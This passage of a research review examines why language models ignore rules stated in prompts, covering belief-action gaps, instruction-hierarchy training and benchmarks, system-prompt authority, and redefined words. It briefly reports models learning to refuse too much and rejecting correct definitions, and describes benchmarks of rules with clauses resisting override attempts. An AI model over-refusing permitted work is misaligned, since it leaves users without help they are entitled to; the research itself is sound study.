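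But the scores may overstate how well the models followed the rules. Kev-9B chose correctly in 83.0% of the same states without answering all the questions about the rules correctly in any of them. It may have used a rule that it couldn't report, but the correct choice may also have been the same under the old and new rules in many states. Comparing the models' choices on the same states with and without the announcement would show how much of the score came from following it.

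### Models that reason before choosing

On the generated states, GPT-6.1 chose the correct action 92.8% of the time when given the history and every time when given only the facts. It had all four relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors (30%), compared with 85% of its errors on the main benchmark. Adding its own factual answers to the prompt made almost no difference, because they often repeated the misreading behind the error. So when the facts were known to be sufficient, the one reasoning model in the study erred mostly by misreading, and code that relied on its answers would have repeated those mistakes.

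Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied a smaller reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, in a maze with a key and a locked door. They used probes to estimate where the model represented itself as being and whether it had the key, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. Their gap is the value lost by not taking the action that those estimates favour:

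gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the chosen action

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned in writing first. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and still chose to move that way.

The size of the reduction is uncertain because the inferred values predicted the model's choices poorly. They correctly predicted which of four moves the model would choose in 29.2% of held-out cases before the model reasoned, barely better than guessing, and in 45.2% afterward. Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a move. In the median case, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, so the second half may often have had little effect on the action.

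The figure was much lower in a medical test of recent general-purpose models. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 2,005 cancer-care decisions based on treatment guidelines and published cases. In 3.1% to 9.1% of all items, depending on the model, the correct next step appeared in the reasoning text, but the model didn't commit to it in its final decision.

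Those percentages are shares of all items, whereas the 73% to 85% above are shares of errors. Qwen 3.6-Plus, which had the largest gap, answered about 31% of the items correctly, so its 9.1% is about 13% of its errors. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had the smallest gap, the share of errors is about 4%. The two studies measure different things even when both results are expressed as shares of errors, because answering factual questions correctly is easier than naming the right treatment step.

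The oncology figure also depends on a program that looks for the correct step in the reasoning text. A model that lists several treatments and rejects the right one could count as having known the answer. Two oncologists agreed with 93% of the program's overall verdicts that they could assess, but they didn't separately check whether the reasoning showed that the model knew the right step. The reply format puts the decision before the reasoning, and if the models wrote in that order, the reasoning could only justify a choice already made. The study left out OpenAI's o-series reasoning models. It also provides little evidence about rules stated in a prompt, because the models apparently had to know the guidelines from training.

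Models with smaller gaps weren't necessarily safer. The most cautious models tended to have the largest gaps, often because they named a suitable treatment and then asked for more information. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap partly because it committed to an action more readily. On the guideline questions, it acted too early or without necessary information in 20.9% of cases, compared with 4.2% to 7.7% for the seven cautious models.

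## Whether the system prompt gives a rule more weight

Developers usually put an agent's policies in the system prompt and expect the model to give them more weight than anything a user writes. The chat software marks the system prompt as coming from the developer, but the model gives marked text more weight only if it has been trained to do so.

### Role markers

In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, "system" messages come from OpenAI and "developer" messages come from whoever built the application. A system prompt in the usual sense is therefore a developer message in OpenAI's terms. The application sets each message's role, so a user who types "this is a system message" is still writing a user message.

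The markers come from a chat template, and some templates don't distinguish the developer's text from the user's. Google's Gemma 3 has no system role, and its template adds the developer's text to the user's message. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, found that putting an instruction in the "system prompt" of Gemma-3-27B made almost no difference to whether the model followed it.

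### Training a model to rank instructions

Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model which of two conflicting messages to follow. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) traces the method to Wallace and colleagues, who in 2024 trained models to ignore requests that conflict with higher-priority instructions and follow the rest. For example, if the system prompt requires English and the user asks for French, the training favors a reply in English.

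In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) later used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini to rank instructions, which raised its average score on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. They warn that a failure to rank instructions is easy to confuse with a failure to follow them at all, and that a model can learn to refuse too much instead of learning the ranking.

The *Model Spec* lists the authority levels in this order:

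1. Root: OpenAI's fixed rules, which nobody can override in a conversation
2. System: OpenAI's other rules and its system messages
3. Developer
4. User
5. Guideline: defaults that a user or developer can override even by implication
6. No authority: tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages

If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one takes precedence. This describes the October 2025 version of the document. OpenAI has since revised it, and UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* links to a December 2025 version with the same top four levels.

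Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) ranks Anthropic first, then operators (the businesses and developers who build on Claude), then users, but calls this "not a strict hierarchy". Operators usually give instructions through the system prompt. Claude should follow an unexplained restriction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. An airline might forbid its assistant to discuss the weather because customers could take a remark about a storm as advice on delays. But users have some entitlements that an operator can't remove.

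These documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow its *Model Spec*. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested models on 596 short prompts covering the whole *Model Spec*. In one prompt, the developer writes that the assistant only ever replies with a single haiku, and the user asks for three to choose from. A compliant reply is one haiku and nothing else. GPT-4o complied on 72% of all the prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%, though most of the *Model Spec* concerns matters other than which instructions take priority.

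### Control Illusion

In *Control Illusion*, first released in 2025, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the best-known evidence that system prompts lack authority. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of conflicting constraints, such as at least 10 sentences against fewer than 5, or all capitals against all lowercase. One constraint went in the system message and the other in the user's message with the task. They also tested each pair with the positions swapped, for a total of 1,200 prompts.

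The table shows the percentage of replies that satisfied a constraint when it was the only one, and the percentage that satisfied only the system constraint when the user's message contradicted it. In the last column, the system message also included an instruction to always follow the constraint.

| Model | Constraint alone | System constraint in a conflict | With emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 10.8 |
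| Qwen 7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 11.8 |
| Llama 70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 31.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 63.8 |

Some replies satisfied neither constraint, so Geng and colleagues also calculated a priority adherence ratio from the replies that satisfied exactly one:

PAR = system constraint only / (system constraint only + user constraint only)

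Every pair appears both ways round, so a model unaffected by which message a constraint came from would score about 50%. GPT-4o mini came close, at 47.5%. Claude scored 23.6% and Qwen 14.4%, so both favored the constraints in the user's message.

The models also had preferences of their own. To measure these, Geng and colleagues put both constraints in the user's message, in both orders, and computed a constraint bias:

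CB = (share following constraint 1 − share following constraint 2) / (sum of the two shares)

A bias of 0.5 means that the model follows one constraint three times as often as the other, and many of the measured biases were larger. All six models were biased toward lowercase over capitals, more sentences over fewer, and leaving keywords out over including them. Geng and colleagues suggest that the bias toward lowercase comes from the training text, where capitals are rare. If a system prompt requires capitals and the user asks for lowercase, the model's bias therefore favors the user's instruction.

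Replies seldom mentioned the conflict, with rates ranging from 0.1% for Qwen to 20.3% for Llama 70B. When GPT-4o did mention it, the reply almost never satisfied only the user's constraint, but about half of those replies satisfied neither constraint.

### CEOs, journals and majorities

Geng and colleagues then removed the system message and put both constraints in a single user message, attributing each to a different source, such as a CEO and an intern. The table gives the percentage of decided replies that followed the source with more standing.

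| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* paper over blog | Expert majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 14.4 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 77.8 |

The researchers conclude that social cues learned in pretraining influence models more than the system and user roles do. They varied the order of the constraints and which source backed each one, so a model that ignored the cue should score about 50%. The evidence for consensus is fairly good, since all three models scored well above that. The evidence for the other two cues is less convincing. Qwen barely exceeded 50% for the CEO, and Claude followed the intern and the blog more often than the CEO and the journal, which is hard to reconcile with a learned preference for authority.

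The comparison with the first column is also uneven. In the system-prompt test, the favored constraint always came first, in its own message, while the rival constraint came later, alongside the task. Geng and colleagues report that order mattered little in the cue tests, but those tests used only one message.

### Role, position and message boundaries

To isolate the effect of the system prompt, Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on 41 pairs of conflicting constraints, such as writing in JSON and writing in plain prose. They either put one constraint in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, or put both in the user's message. Depending on the model, the system constraint was followed in 10% to 96% of conflicts, although every model followed at least 94% of constraints given without a conflicting one. Moving a constraint from the user's message to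 the system prompt raised compliance with it by 45 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B and 20 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but lowered it by 26 and 29 points in two Llama models.

Part of the Llamas' drop could come from splitting the constraints across two messages rather than from the system role itself. Only one of the two arrangements splits them, and Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) show in *Position, Role or Label?* that this alone can change which instruction a model follows. They tested 14 open-weight models, most of them with reasoning both on and off. When two conflicting lines shared one message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the lines were in separate messages, the models followed the first in 23% to 63% of such replies.

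Laddha and colleagues avoided the problem by sending the same policy, word for word, either as a real system message or as a user message labeled as the operator's policy. In a typical scenario, the model has to list data fields, and each source specifies a different style of capitals and hyphens.

When the policy came first in the real system message and a later line conflicted with it, Qwen 3 models followed the policy 6% to 17% of the time and Qwen 3.5 models 12% to 42%. The rate was 63% for gpt-oss-20b and 76% for gpt-oss-120b, two models that OpenAI trained to rank system, developer and user messages. These figures exclude replies that followed neither line. With those replies included, the rates were 35% for gpt-oss-20b and 51% for gpt-oss-120b.

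Averaged over all tasks, every Qwen model followed the policy less often when it was a system message than when it was labelled user text, by 5 to 38 points. For gpt-oss, the effect depended on the task. Putting the policy in the developer role raised the rate at which the model followed it by 11 to 14 points for conflicts about format, and by 19 to 26 points for conflicts about the order of steps or whether to refuse. It lowered the rate by 11 to 14 points when the model had to call a tool or write a file.

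The drop on tool tasks may be a side effect of the templates, which write the tool descriptions into the system or developer message. A policy in that message sits beside the tool descriptions, while the labelled version comes after them. No model showed the drop on format tasks, which had no task tools. Whatever the cause, moving a rule into the system prompt changes its position as well as its rank.

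### Newer models do much better

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between a system rule and a user request. The rules covered forbidden words, permitted topics, confidential data and tool use. The first column of figures gives compliance across all 499 conflicts. The other columns compare three versions of the rule on 99 direct requests to break it: the rule alone, the rule with clauses that close loopholes and reject attempts to override it, and a version that also prescribes the exact refusal.

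| Model | All conflicts (%) | Rule alone | With anti-override clauses | With scripted refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6 | 93.5 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 91.9 | 98.8 | 95.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 70.1 | 88.6 | 41.1 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 33.1 | 70.6 | 82.0 |
| Average of 32 | 84.6 | 78.3 | 93.2 | 85.0 |

The best of these models followed nearly every system rule, even though stronger models exist as of late 2026. GPT-4o followed fewer than half in Geng's test. The two tests use different conflicts, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the different questions alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. *Control Illusion* is therefore a poor guide to how a leading model behaves now.

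The clauses against overriding added 15 points on average. This seems to contradict IHEval, a 2025 benchmark that found that stating the hierarchy in the prompt helped little, according to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026). Newer models may use such statements better. The clauses also named particular ways around the rule, in addition to stating a ranking. DeepSeek's score collapsed in the last column because a reply had to both keep the rule and give the prescribed refusal to pass, so replies that kept the rule but used other words failed.

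Some rules remained hard for models to follow. On average, models followed a ban on all tool calls only 53% of the time, compared with 90% for a ban on one particular tool. Models are heavily trained to use tools to finish tasks, and that habit may lead them to break the blanket ban, though McCauley and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The benchmark doesn't test the same rules in the user's message, so it can't show how much of GPT-5.4's 98.3% is due to the rules being in the system prompt. A model might have followed many of them wherever they appeared.

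### Longer conversations

McCauley and colleagues used a single user turn, as did Geng and colleagues, and Guo and Wolfe list longer conversations among their next steps. A support chat can run to dozens of turns, and high compliance on the first reply is weak evidence of compliance on the fortieth. SysBench, a 2024 benchmark of realistic multi-turn conversations, found that even basic control through system messages was brittle, but the models it tested are now very old.

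A rule stated early may lose its effect as a conversation grows. In Laddha's tests, the Qwen models usually followed later messages over earlier ones, and a system prompt comes before all the others. An early rule can also be dropped from the input. When a ChatGPT conversation becomes too long for the model, OpenAI's software keeps only the newest and most relevant parts, so it may remove a rule that the user typed near the start.

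### A rule with no opposing instruction

In all these conflicts, somebody asks for the opposite of what the system prompt requires. Semantic override involves no such request. When a prompt redefines π as 462 and the model answers 3, the redefinition is the only instruction present, so a ranking of instructions does not apply.

Under OpenAI's hierarchy, the model should clearly follow the instruction in such a case, because a learned habit isn't an instruction and has no authority. Even OpenAI's written defaults mostly give way to a user's wishes. In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, for example, a user who asks the model to roast them should generally get a roast, despite a default policy against abuse. If the model follows the habit anyway, the failure is in carrying out the instruction.

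A rough model shows why training on conflicts between messages need not help. Suppose three influences simply add up, in nats:

log-odds of obeying the rule = *s* − *u* − *h*

Here *s* is the support that the system rule gives to the required answer, *u* is the pull of an opposing user instruction, and *h* is the pull of a habit. In one invented case, *s* = 3, *u* = 4 and there is no habit. In another, *s* = 3, *h* = 4 and the user gives no opposing instruction.

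| Conflict | Before training | If training lowers *u* by 3 | If training raises *s* by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against user instruction | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Rule against habit | −1 | −1 | 2 |

Both kinds of training resolve conflicts between messages, so a model's score on a benchmark of such conflicts doesn't show which kind it received. Only the kind that strengthens the rule also overcomes the habit of using a word's learned meaning. Real networks don't add influences this simply, and priority training may well do some of each. But a developer can't infer from a high score on instruction priority that a model will also follow an unusual definition.

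### ChatGPT and the em dash

ChatGPT became so well known for using em dashes that readers took them as a sign of machine writing. Telling it to stop often failed, and heise online reported in *Sam Altman* that the dashes kept appearing even when the prompt ruled them out.

On 14 November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that if users put the request in their custom instructions, a setting that applies across conversations, ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do". OpenAI confirmed this on Threads, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence*. By saying "finally", Altman conceded that users had given the instruction before and it hadn't worked.

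If a developer banned em dashes and a user asked for them, the developer's rule would take priority under OpenAI's ranking. But when a user banned them in custom instructions, no instruction at any level of the hierarchy conflicted with the ban, and the model still used them.

A style rule is also unusually easy to break. As with misread symbols in a program, rare slips add up, because the model can slip at every pause in a sentence. Suppose a reply has 50 places where an em dash would fit, and an instruction against em dashes cuts the chance of one to 1% at each place, independently of the others. The chance that the reply has none is then 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so roughly two replies in five break the rule. Reducing that to one in twenty requires a chance of about 0.1% at each place.

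Altman's post gives no cause for the improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1* announcement, from the same month, describes a model that follows instructions more closely, which would be enough to explain the improvement. Where the user puts the rule might matter too. Digital Trends reported in *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters* that the change works through the settings and that a request typed in the chat may not be enough. Neither the announcement nor the news report gives a success rate for either placement. A request typed in the chat might also be many messages old by the time the model breaks it.

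### Moving a definition

Most studies of redefined words, symbols and labels don't isolate the effect of where the definition is placed. They vary the definition, its wording or the word it applies to, but keep it in one part of the input. Laddha and colleagues come closest to testing placement, but they moved commands that competed with other explicit commands, and they found opposite results for Qwen and gpt-oss. These results give no good reason to assume that a glossary works better in the system prompt.

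A direct test could extend Wang's experiment with "doctor" and "forest" by putting the same definition in either the system prompt or a user message, at the same distance from the question. Both versions would be repeated with a neutral word in place of "doctor". Suppose that with the definition in the user message, the margin in favor of "forest" is 8 nats for "doctor" and 16 for the neutral word, and that with the definition in the system prompt, the margins are 10 and 18. The system prompt would then have strengthened the definition by 2 nats, but the usual meaning of "doctor" would still reduce the margin by 8 nats.

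## Why an error can survive a stated rule

Suppose the prompt contains the distribution agreement from the first section, including its definition of "Trademarks" as the names in Exhibit A. Another company starts using a similar name that is not in the exhibit, and the model still answers that the distributor must report it. That answer could have at least five causes.

| Explanation | What happened in this example | What should reduce such errors |
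|---|---|---|
| The prior outweighs the rule | The usual meaning of "trademark" had more influence than the definition | An unfamiliar word in place of "Trademarks" |
| The model misreads the rule | It took the definition to cover Exhibit A and anything similar | Wording that says what the definition excludes |
| The model fails to combine the rule with the facts | It read the definition correctly but did not check the name against Exhibit A | A statement that the name is not in Exhibit A |
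| Training taught the model to question odd definitions | It treated the narrow definition as a drafting mistake | A statement that the narrow meaning is deliberate |
| The answer key is wrong or disputed | Another clause requires the report, so the model was right | A new key from people who have checked the whole contract |

Several of these causes can contribute to one error, and a test that records only accuracy can't tell them apart.

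### The definition as evidence

The first explanation is often put in terms of Bayesian inference, partly because of a theory about *in-context learning*, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argued in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that this ability comes from the coherence of ordinary documents. A biography is about one person for many pages, so to predict its text well, a model has to infer the subject, or *latent concept*, from the words so far. When a prompt contains examples, the model infers the concept they share in the same way.

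Xie and colleagues tested the idea on a small artificial dataset with this kind of coherence. Transformers, the design behind current language models, and an older type of network both learned from examples in the prompt. The models also reproduced some quirks of real language models, such as sensitivity to the order of the examples. According to the 2023 survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, theirs was the first Bayesian account of in-context learning, and several later versions relaxed its assumptions.

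In Bayesian inference, new evidence multiplies the odds a reasoner starts with. With logarithms, this becomes addition:

log-odds after the definition = log-odds before it + evidence from the definition

Suppose the usual meaning of "doctor" puts "hospital" 6 nats ahead of "forest". If a definition in the prompt adds 10 nats in favor of "forest", then "forest" leads by 4 nats. If the definition adds only 5 nats, "hospital" still leads by 1 nat, and semantic override occurs. On this account, errors should be most common where the prior is strongest, and more evidence for the definition should reduce them.

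### Flipped labels

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested whether examples can overcome a prior by reversing the labels on the examples in the prompt. For example, positive film reviews would be labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive". The answer key kept the original labels, so a model that followed the examples would score well below the 50% it could get by guessing.

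When the experimenters flipped the labels in the examples, small models' scores fell only slightly, which means they mostly kept the usual labels. Large models fell well below 50%. The GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing, even when every example had a flipped label. When the experimenters used labels unrelated to the task, small models lost more accuracy than large ones, which also suggests that small models had relied on what the labels normally mean.

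This is the opposite of the early Redefine results, where larger models were worse at accepting a new value for π. But a set of flipped examples shows the new convention in use several times, while a Redefine item states it once. Even on Redefine, one worked example helped the largest PaLM considerably. Larger models may therefore have been better at learning from examples without being better at following a rule that was only stated.

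A later test, *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), also concludes that small models cannot flip their labels. It compares a model's answers when given instructions alone, correctly labelled examples, and consistently relabelled examples. For questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the relabelling changes entailment to neutral, neutral to contradiction, and contradiction to entailment. Every label changes, so a model can't get partial credit by ignoring the relabelling.

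Saying that language models cannot follow reassigned labels is probably too strong as a general claim. In the codebook study by Mishra and colleagues, Mistral-7B often gave the reassigned labels when the examples used them, even if it was partly copying.

All of these experiments are about examples, and a written definition may not act on a model in the same way.

### If a definition added a fixed amount of evidence

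The simplest Bayesian account makes a precise prediction about a written definition. Let *e* be the evidence the definition adds for "forest". Let the prior strength *p* be the lead of "hospital" over "forest" when the prompt doesn't redefine "doctor", and let *p₀* be the same lead when a neutral word such as "class" replaces "doctor". All three are in nats.

Margin with the familiar word = *e* − *p*

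Margin with the neutral word = *e* − *p₀*

Interference = (*e* − *p₀*) − (*e* − *p*) = *p* − *p₀*

The evidence cancels out. If *e* is the same for every word and *p₀* doesn't vary with *p*, each extra nat of prior reduces the margin by exactly one nat, and a graph of interference against prior strength has a slope of 1.

Wang measured much lower slopes, about 0.1 overall and at most about 0.2 in any family. Prior strength varied by more than 20 nats across items and models, so with a slope of 1, interference would also vary by more than 20 nats. In the fitted line without controls, it varies by about 1.7 nats.

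Wang did not use the slopes to estimate how models weigh evidence, so this comparison is an inference that depends on several assumptions. The definition may not add the same evidence for every word. For example, a model might give more weight to a more surprising definition, which would lower the slope. The neutral word's prior may not be constant either. If "hospital" is simply a more common word than "forest", some of its lead will appear with both "class" and "doctor", and that part cancels out when the interference is calculated.

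Measurement noise also lowers a slope. Wang estimated each prior from a single prompt, and the association at work in the full prompt may be stronger or weaker than that estimate. If these discrepancies are unrelated to the true prior, then in a regression without other variables:

measured slope = true slope × (variance of the true prior) / (variance of the true prior + variance of the noise)

The noise would need four times the variance of the true prior to make a true slope of 1 appear as 0.2. That seems like a lot, and an experimenter could easily check it by measuring every prior with two different wordings. If the errors from the two wordings were independent, that much noise would leave a correlation of only about 0.2 between the two sets of estimates.

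Unless the noise is that large or another assumption fails badly, a definition does more than add a fixed amount of evidence against the learned meaning. Wang cites an account by Zhu and Griffiths in which a reasoner with limited computation gives too little weight to new evidence but full weight to the prior. This doesn't solve the problem, because it makes *e* smaller but *e* cancels out, so the predicted slope is still 1.

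The low slopes don't refute the theory of Xie and colleagues, however, because in their account the model infers a concept and not just an answer. Suppose a model gives 99% probability to the concept "this prompt uses the new meaning" and 1% to "the usual meaning still applies". Under the new meaning, "hospital" has a probability of 0.001. The model's overall probability for "hospital" is a weighted average:

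P(hospital) = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × P(hospital under the usual meaning)

If the usual meaning gives "hospital" a probability of 0.01, the total is 0.00109. If it gives "hospital" 0.1, the total is 0.00199. The prior for "hospital" grows by 2.3 nats, but the margin shrinks by only 0.6 nats if the probability of "forest" stays about the same. The slope is therefore about 0.26. Between 0.1 and 0.5, it would be about 0.7.

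This version therefore allows low slopes and predicts that they steepen as the prior gets stronger. Wang reports that average interference rises steadily across ten groups of items ranked by prior strength. Testing whether the rise also steepens would show whether models behave this way.

### Filling in a missing condition

A model could also give full weight to a rule it has misread. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* contains some of the clearest examples. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold made false versions of 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software terms, removing a phrase from 2,678 and replacing words in the other 1,940. They then asked six model configurations, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whether each definition was correct.

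In 78 cases, both reasoning models (GPT-5.2 with reasoning and Claude Opus 4.6) accepted a false definition that at least one of the other configurations rejected. One was "standby redundancy", in which a system keeps spare parts inactive until a primary part fails. In the false version, the spares stay inactive until a failure occurs, with no mention of the primary part. GPT-5.2 accepted it and wrote that the spare takes over when the *primary* element fails, restoring the phrase that the researchers had removed. Opus accepted a false definition of "demand paging", a way of moving data between two kinds of computer storage. The definition omitted where the data went, but Opus wrote that it went into main memory.

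If a model does this with a rule it is supposed to apply, it may appear to have read the stated rule but follow the usual version. Asking it to repeat the rule word for word wouldn't reveal the problem, but asking it to explain the rule in its own words might, as it did here.

The 78 cases are limited evidence. They are less than 2% of the false definitions, and Ejaz, Peña and Herbold don't report how many involved filling in the missing part. The comparison also doesn't show that reasoning caused the errors. Each of the four configurations without reasoning rejected about 90% or more of the false definitions, so at least one was likely to reject almost any false definition. The prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation, so a model may have restored the missing phrase only when justifying an answer it had already given.

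Opus made most of its errors for a different reason. It read the definition correctly but applied a looser standard. It accepted 37% of all the false definitions and more than half of those with a missing phrase. In a sample of 50 such acceptances, it had noticed or discussed the altered part 62% of the time and judged the definition good enough.

### A signal the answer doesn't reflect

In the third explanation, the model reads the rule and the facts correctly but doesn't apply the rule to the facts. Agents that answered every factual question correctly and then chose the wrong action fit this pattern. Some researchers look for this inside the model by checking whether the information was present when the model answered incorrectly.

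Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, on 400 patient messages and short case descriptions. Physicians had judged that 144 of them contained a hazard, such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. In the prompt, the researchers asked whether the message contained any hazard that required action. Qwen flagged 65 of the 144, a *sensitivity* of 45.1%. A linear probe trained on Qwen's activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. The researchers subtract the sensitivity from the AUROC and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the information in the model's activations and its replies.

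These two figures measure different things. AUROC measures how often the probe ranks a hazard above a harmless case, regardless of the alarm threshold. Sensitivity is the share of hazards that score above a particular threshold. A system could rank every hazard above every harmless case, for an AUROC of 100%, and still flag only 45% of the hazards because its threshold was too high.

It is fairer to compare the probe with Qwen's replies on accuracy. At its best layer, the probe classified 96.3% of the cases correctly. Qwen's replies were right on 65 hazards and 216 harmless cases, or 70.3% of the total. The gap is 26 percentage points, about half the reported gap.

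Some of that gap comes from how Basu and colleagues scored the replies. A program counted a hazard as detected only if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor", but Qwen often wrote that someone should contact the patient's healthcare provider, which the program didn't count. A revised program raised sensitivity to 72.9%, so 40 of the 79 apparent misses depended on the list of phrases. Also, 21 of the 144 hazards concerned privacy, where advice to see a doctor may not be the right response.

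The probe's score may also overstate how well Qwen internally distinguished hazards from harmless cases. Most of the hazards (132 of 144) were written by a physician for the study, while most of the harmless cases (188 of 256) were real patient messages. A probe that detected only the source of each case would have an AUROC of about 83%. The source can't explain the whole result, because even if all of the probe's ranking errors were among the physician-written cases, it would still have ranked about 92% of the hazard-harmless pairs in that group correctly. Among the real messages, though, the figure could be as low as about 70%.

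The probe did almost as well at the first layer, with an AUROC of about 96%. Qwen has done little processing by then, so the probe may have relied largely on which words a message contained. The probe had also trained on the physicians' labels, whereas Qwen had only a brief instruction. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that Qwen had reached a judgement.

A signal that represents a hazard may still have no effect on the answer. Later layers might not use it, or might use it for something else, such as the tone of the reply. To test this, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the answer changes. Basu and colleagues computed the average difference between Qwen's activations on the hazards it detected and on those it missed, then added this difference while Qwen was answering. At a moderate strength, the addition corrected 5 of the 79 misses and turned 5 of the 65 correct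 detections into misses, while a random change corrected 7 and lost 7. Adding the computed difference at ten times that strength corrected 19 misses and lost 4 detections.

Another method found 3,695 features in the model associated with hazards. Setting the top 20 to the average level they had in correctly detected cases changed no detections. These failures are consistent with the model not using the signal, but they could also mean that the researchers changed the wrong part of it, or that later layers undid the change.

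The prompt in this study never defined a hazard, so the study provides no direct evidence about stated rules. The agent tests provide better evidence for the third explanation. Code that applied the rules to the model's own factual answers often chose the right action when the model hadn't, so in those cases the answers contained enough information to choose correctly.

### Doubting the definition

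Developers train models to correct false statements, so a model might treat an odd definition as an error and challenge it, even when the user intends the model to follow it. Claude's rejection of a NAND gate with an unusual description may be an example.

Most models in the terminology study rejected most of the correct definitions. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold had expected the models to recognise correct definitions easily and to miss the false ones, but found the opposite. Opus accepted 74.6% of the correct definitions, while the other five configurations accepted only 16.3% to 37.8%. GPT-5.2 without reasoning rejected 96.2% of the false definitions but also 83.7% of the correct ones. When the researchers read samples of the wrong rejections, they found faulty reasons in 86% to 98% of cases for every configuration except GPT-5.2 with reasoning, which usually gave a coherent reason but applied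 too strict a standard.

The wording of the prompt may have encouraged the models to be too critical. Asking whether a definition is correct invites criticism, whereas a contract or glossary just states what a word means. The published prompt also has a place for the definition but no separate place for the term. If the models saw a definition without the word it defined, they had good reason to call it incomplete. The study therefore shows that models can be too critical of definitions when asked to judge them. It doesn't show that they reject definitions they have been told to use, or that training caused the habit.

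In Wang's tests, game rules produced more interference than technical documents did, even when only the instruction-tuned models are counted. If doubt were the main problem, game rules should have produced less, because odd definitions are normal in games. The game prompt also had a different question format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the setting, but it doesn't support the fourth explanation.

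Questioning a definition is sometimes reasonable. In *Can a town be a museum?*, the legal writer Bryan Garner describes a principle that he and Justice Antonin Scalia defended in a book on interpreting legal texts. They argue that readers should presume a drafter did not intend a counterintuitive definition, because the defined word is the most important part of the definition's context. A model that reads a strange definition in light of the word's ordinary meaning may be doing what some judges would do.

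### When the answer itself is disputed

If lawyers can disagree about what a definition means, a test with one correct answer per question will sometimes mark a reasonable reading as an error. Garner gives the example of a document that states "dog means cat". One reader may conclude that "dog" now refers only to cats, and another that it covers both cats and dogs. Careful drafters write "means" for the first reading and "includes" for the second, but litigants still dispute which one applies.

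Some items in the terminology study have a similar problem. The standard defines "conversational" as describing a system in which the interaction between the user and the system resembles a human dialogue. The false version leaves out "between the user and the system". All six configurations accepted it, and a person might well do the same, since the interaction could hardly be between anyone else. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold acknowledge that people would struggle to spot such a subtle omission. Of the 69 false definitions that every configuration accepted, 62 were missing a phrase. Listeners routinely fill in such gaps in ordinary conversation, so the "standby redundancy" error may reflect sensible reading as much as a failure to read.

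If the answer key is wrong, no change to the prompt should reliably fix the "error". When strong models agree on an answer that the key marks wrong, the key may be faulty or the models may share a prior. Distinguishing between these explanations requires answers from people who haven't seen the key.

### Legal definitions and ordinary readers

People also let a word's usual meaning affect their decisions after they are given a definition. In *When Prior Knowledge and Law Collide*, Smith (1993) had psychology students act as jurors. Some heard the legal definition of burglary, which requires that a person knowingly enter a building without authority and intend to commit a felony there. These jurors convicted in every typical case, such as a man who breaks into a house and steals a television, but in only 39% of the atypical cases that also met the definition, such as a man who climbs into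 a warehouse to set it on fire.

A separate group answered questions about each requirement and found them all met in 93% of the typical cases and 88% of the atypical ones, so the facts were reasonably clear. The result resembles that of the agents that read a situation correctly and then chose the wrong action, although here different people answered the two sets of questions. The definition reduced convictions for thefts and robberies that weren't burglaries from 77% to 11%, but convictions in the atypical burglaries rose only from 22% to 39%, which wasn't statistically significant.

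In later experiments with kidnapping cases, Smith found that correcting people's mistaken beliefs about the crime helped, but telling them to disregard what they already believed about it didn't.

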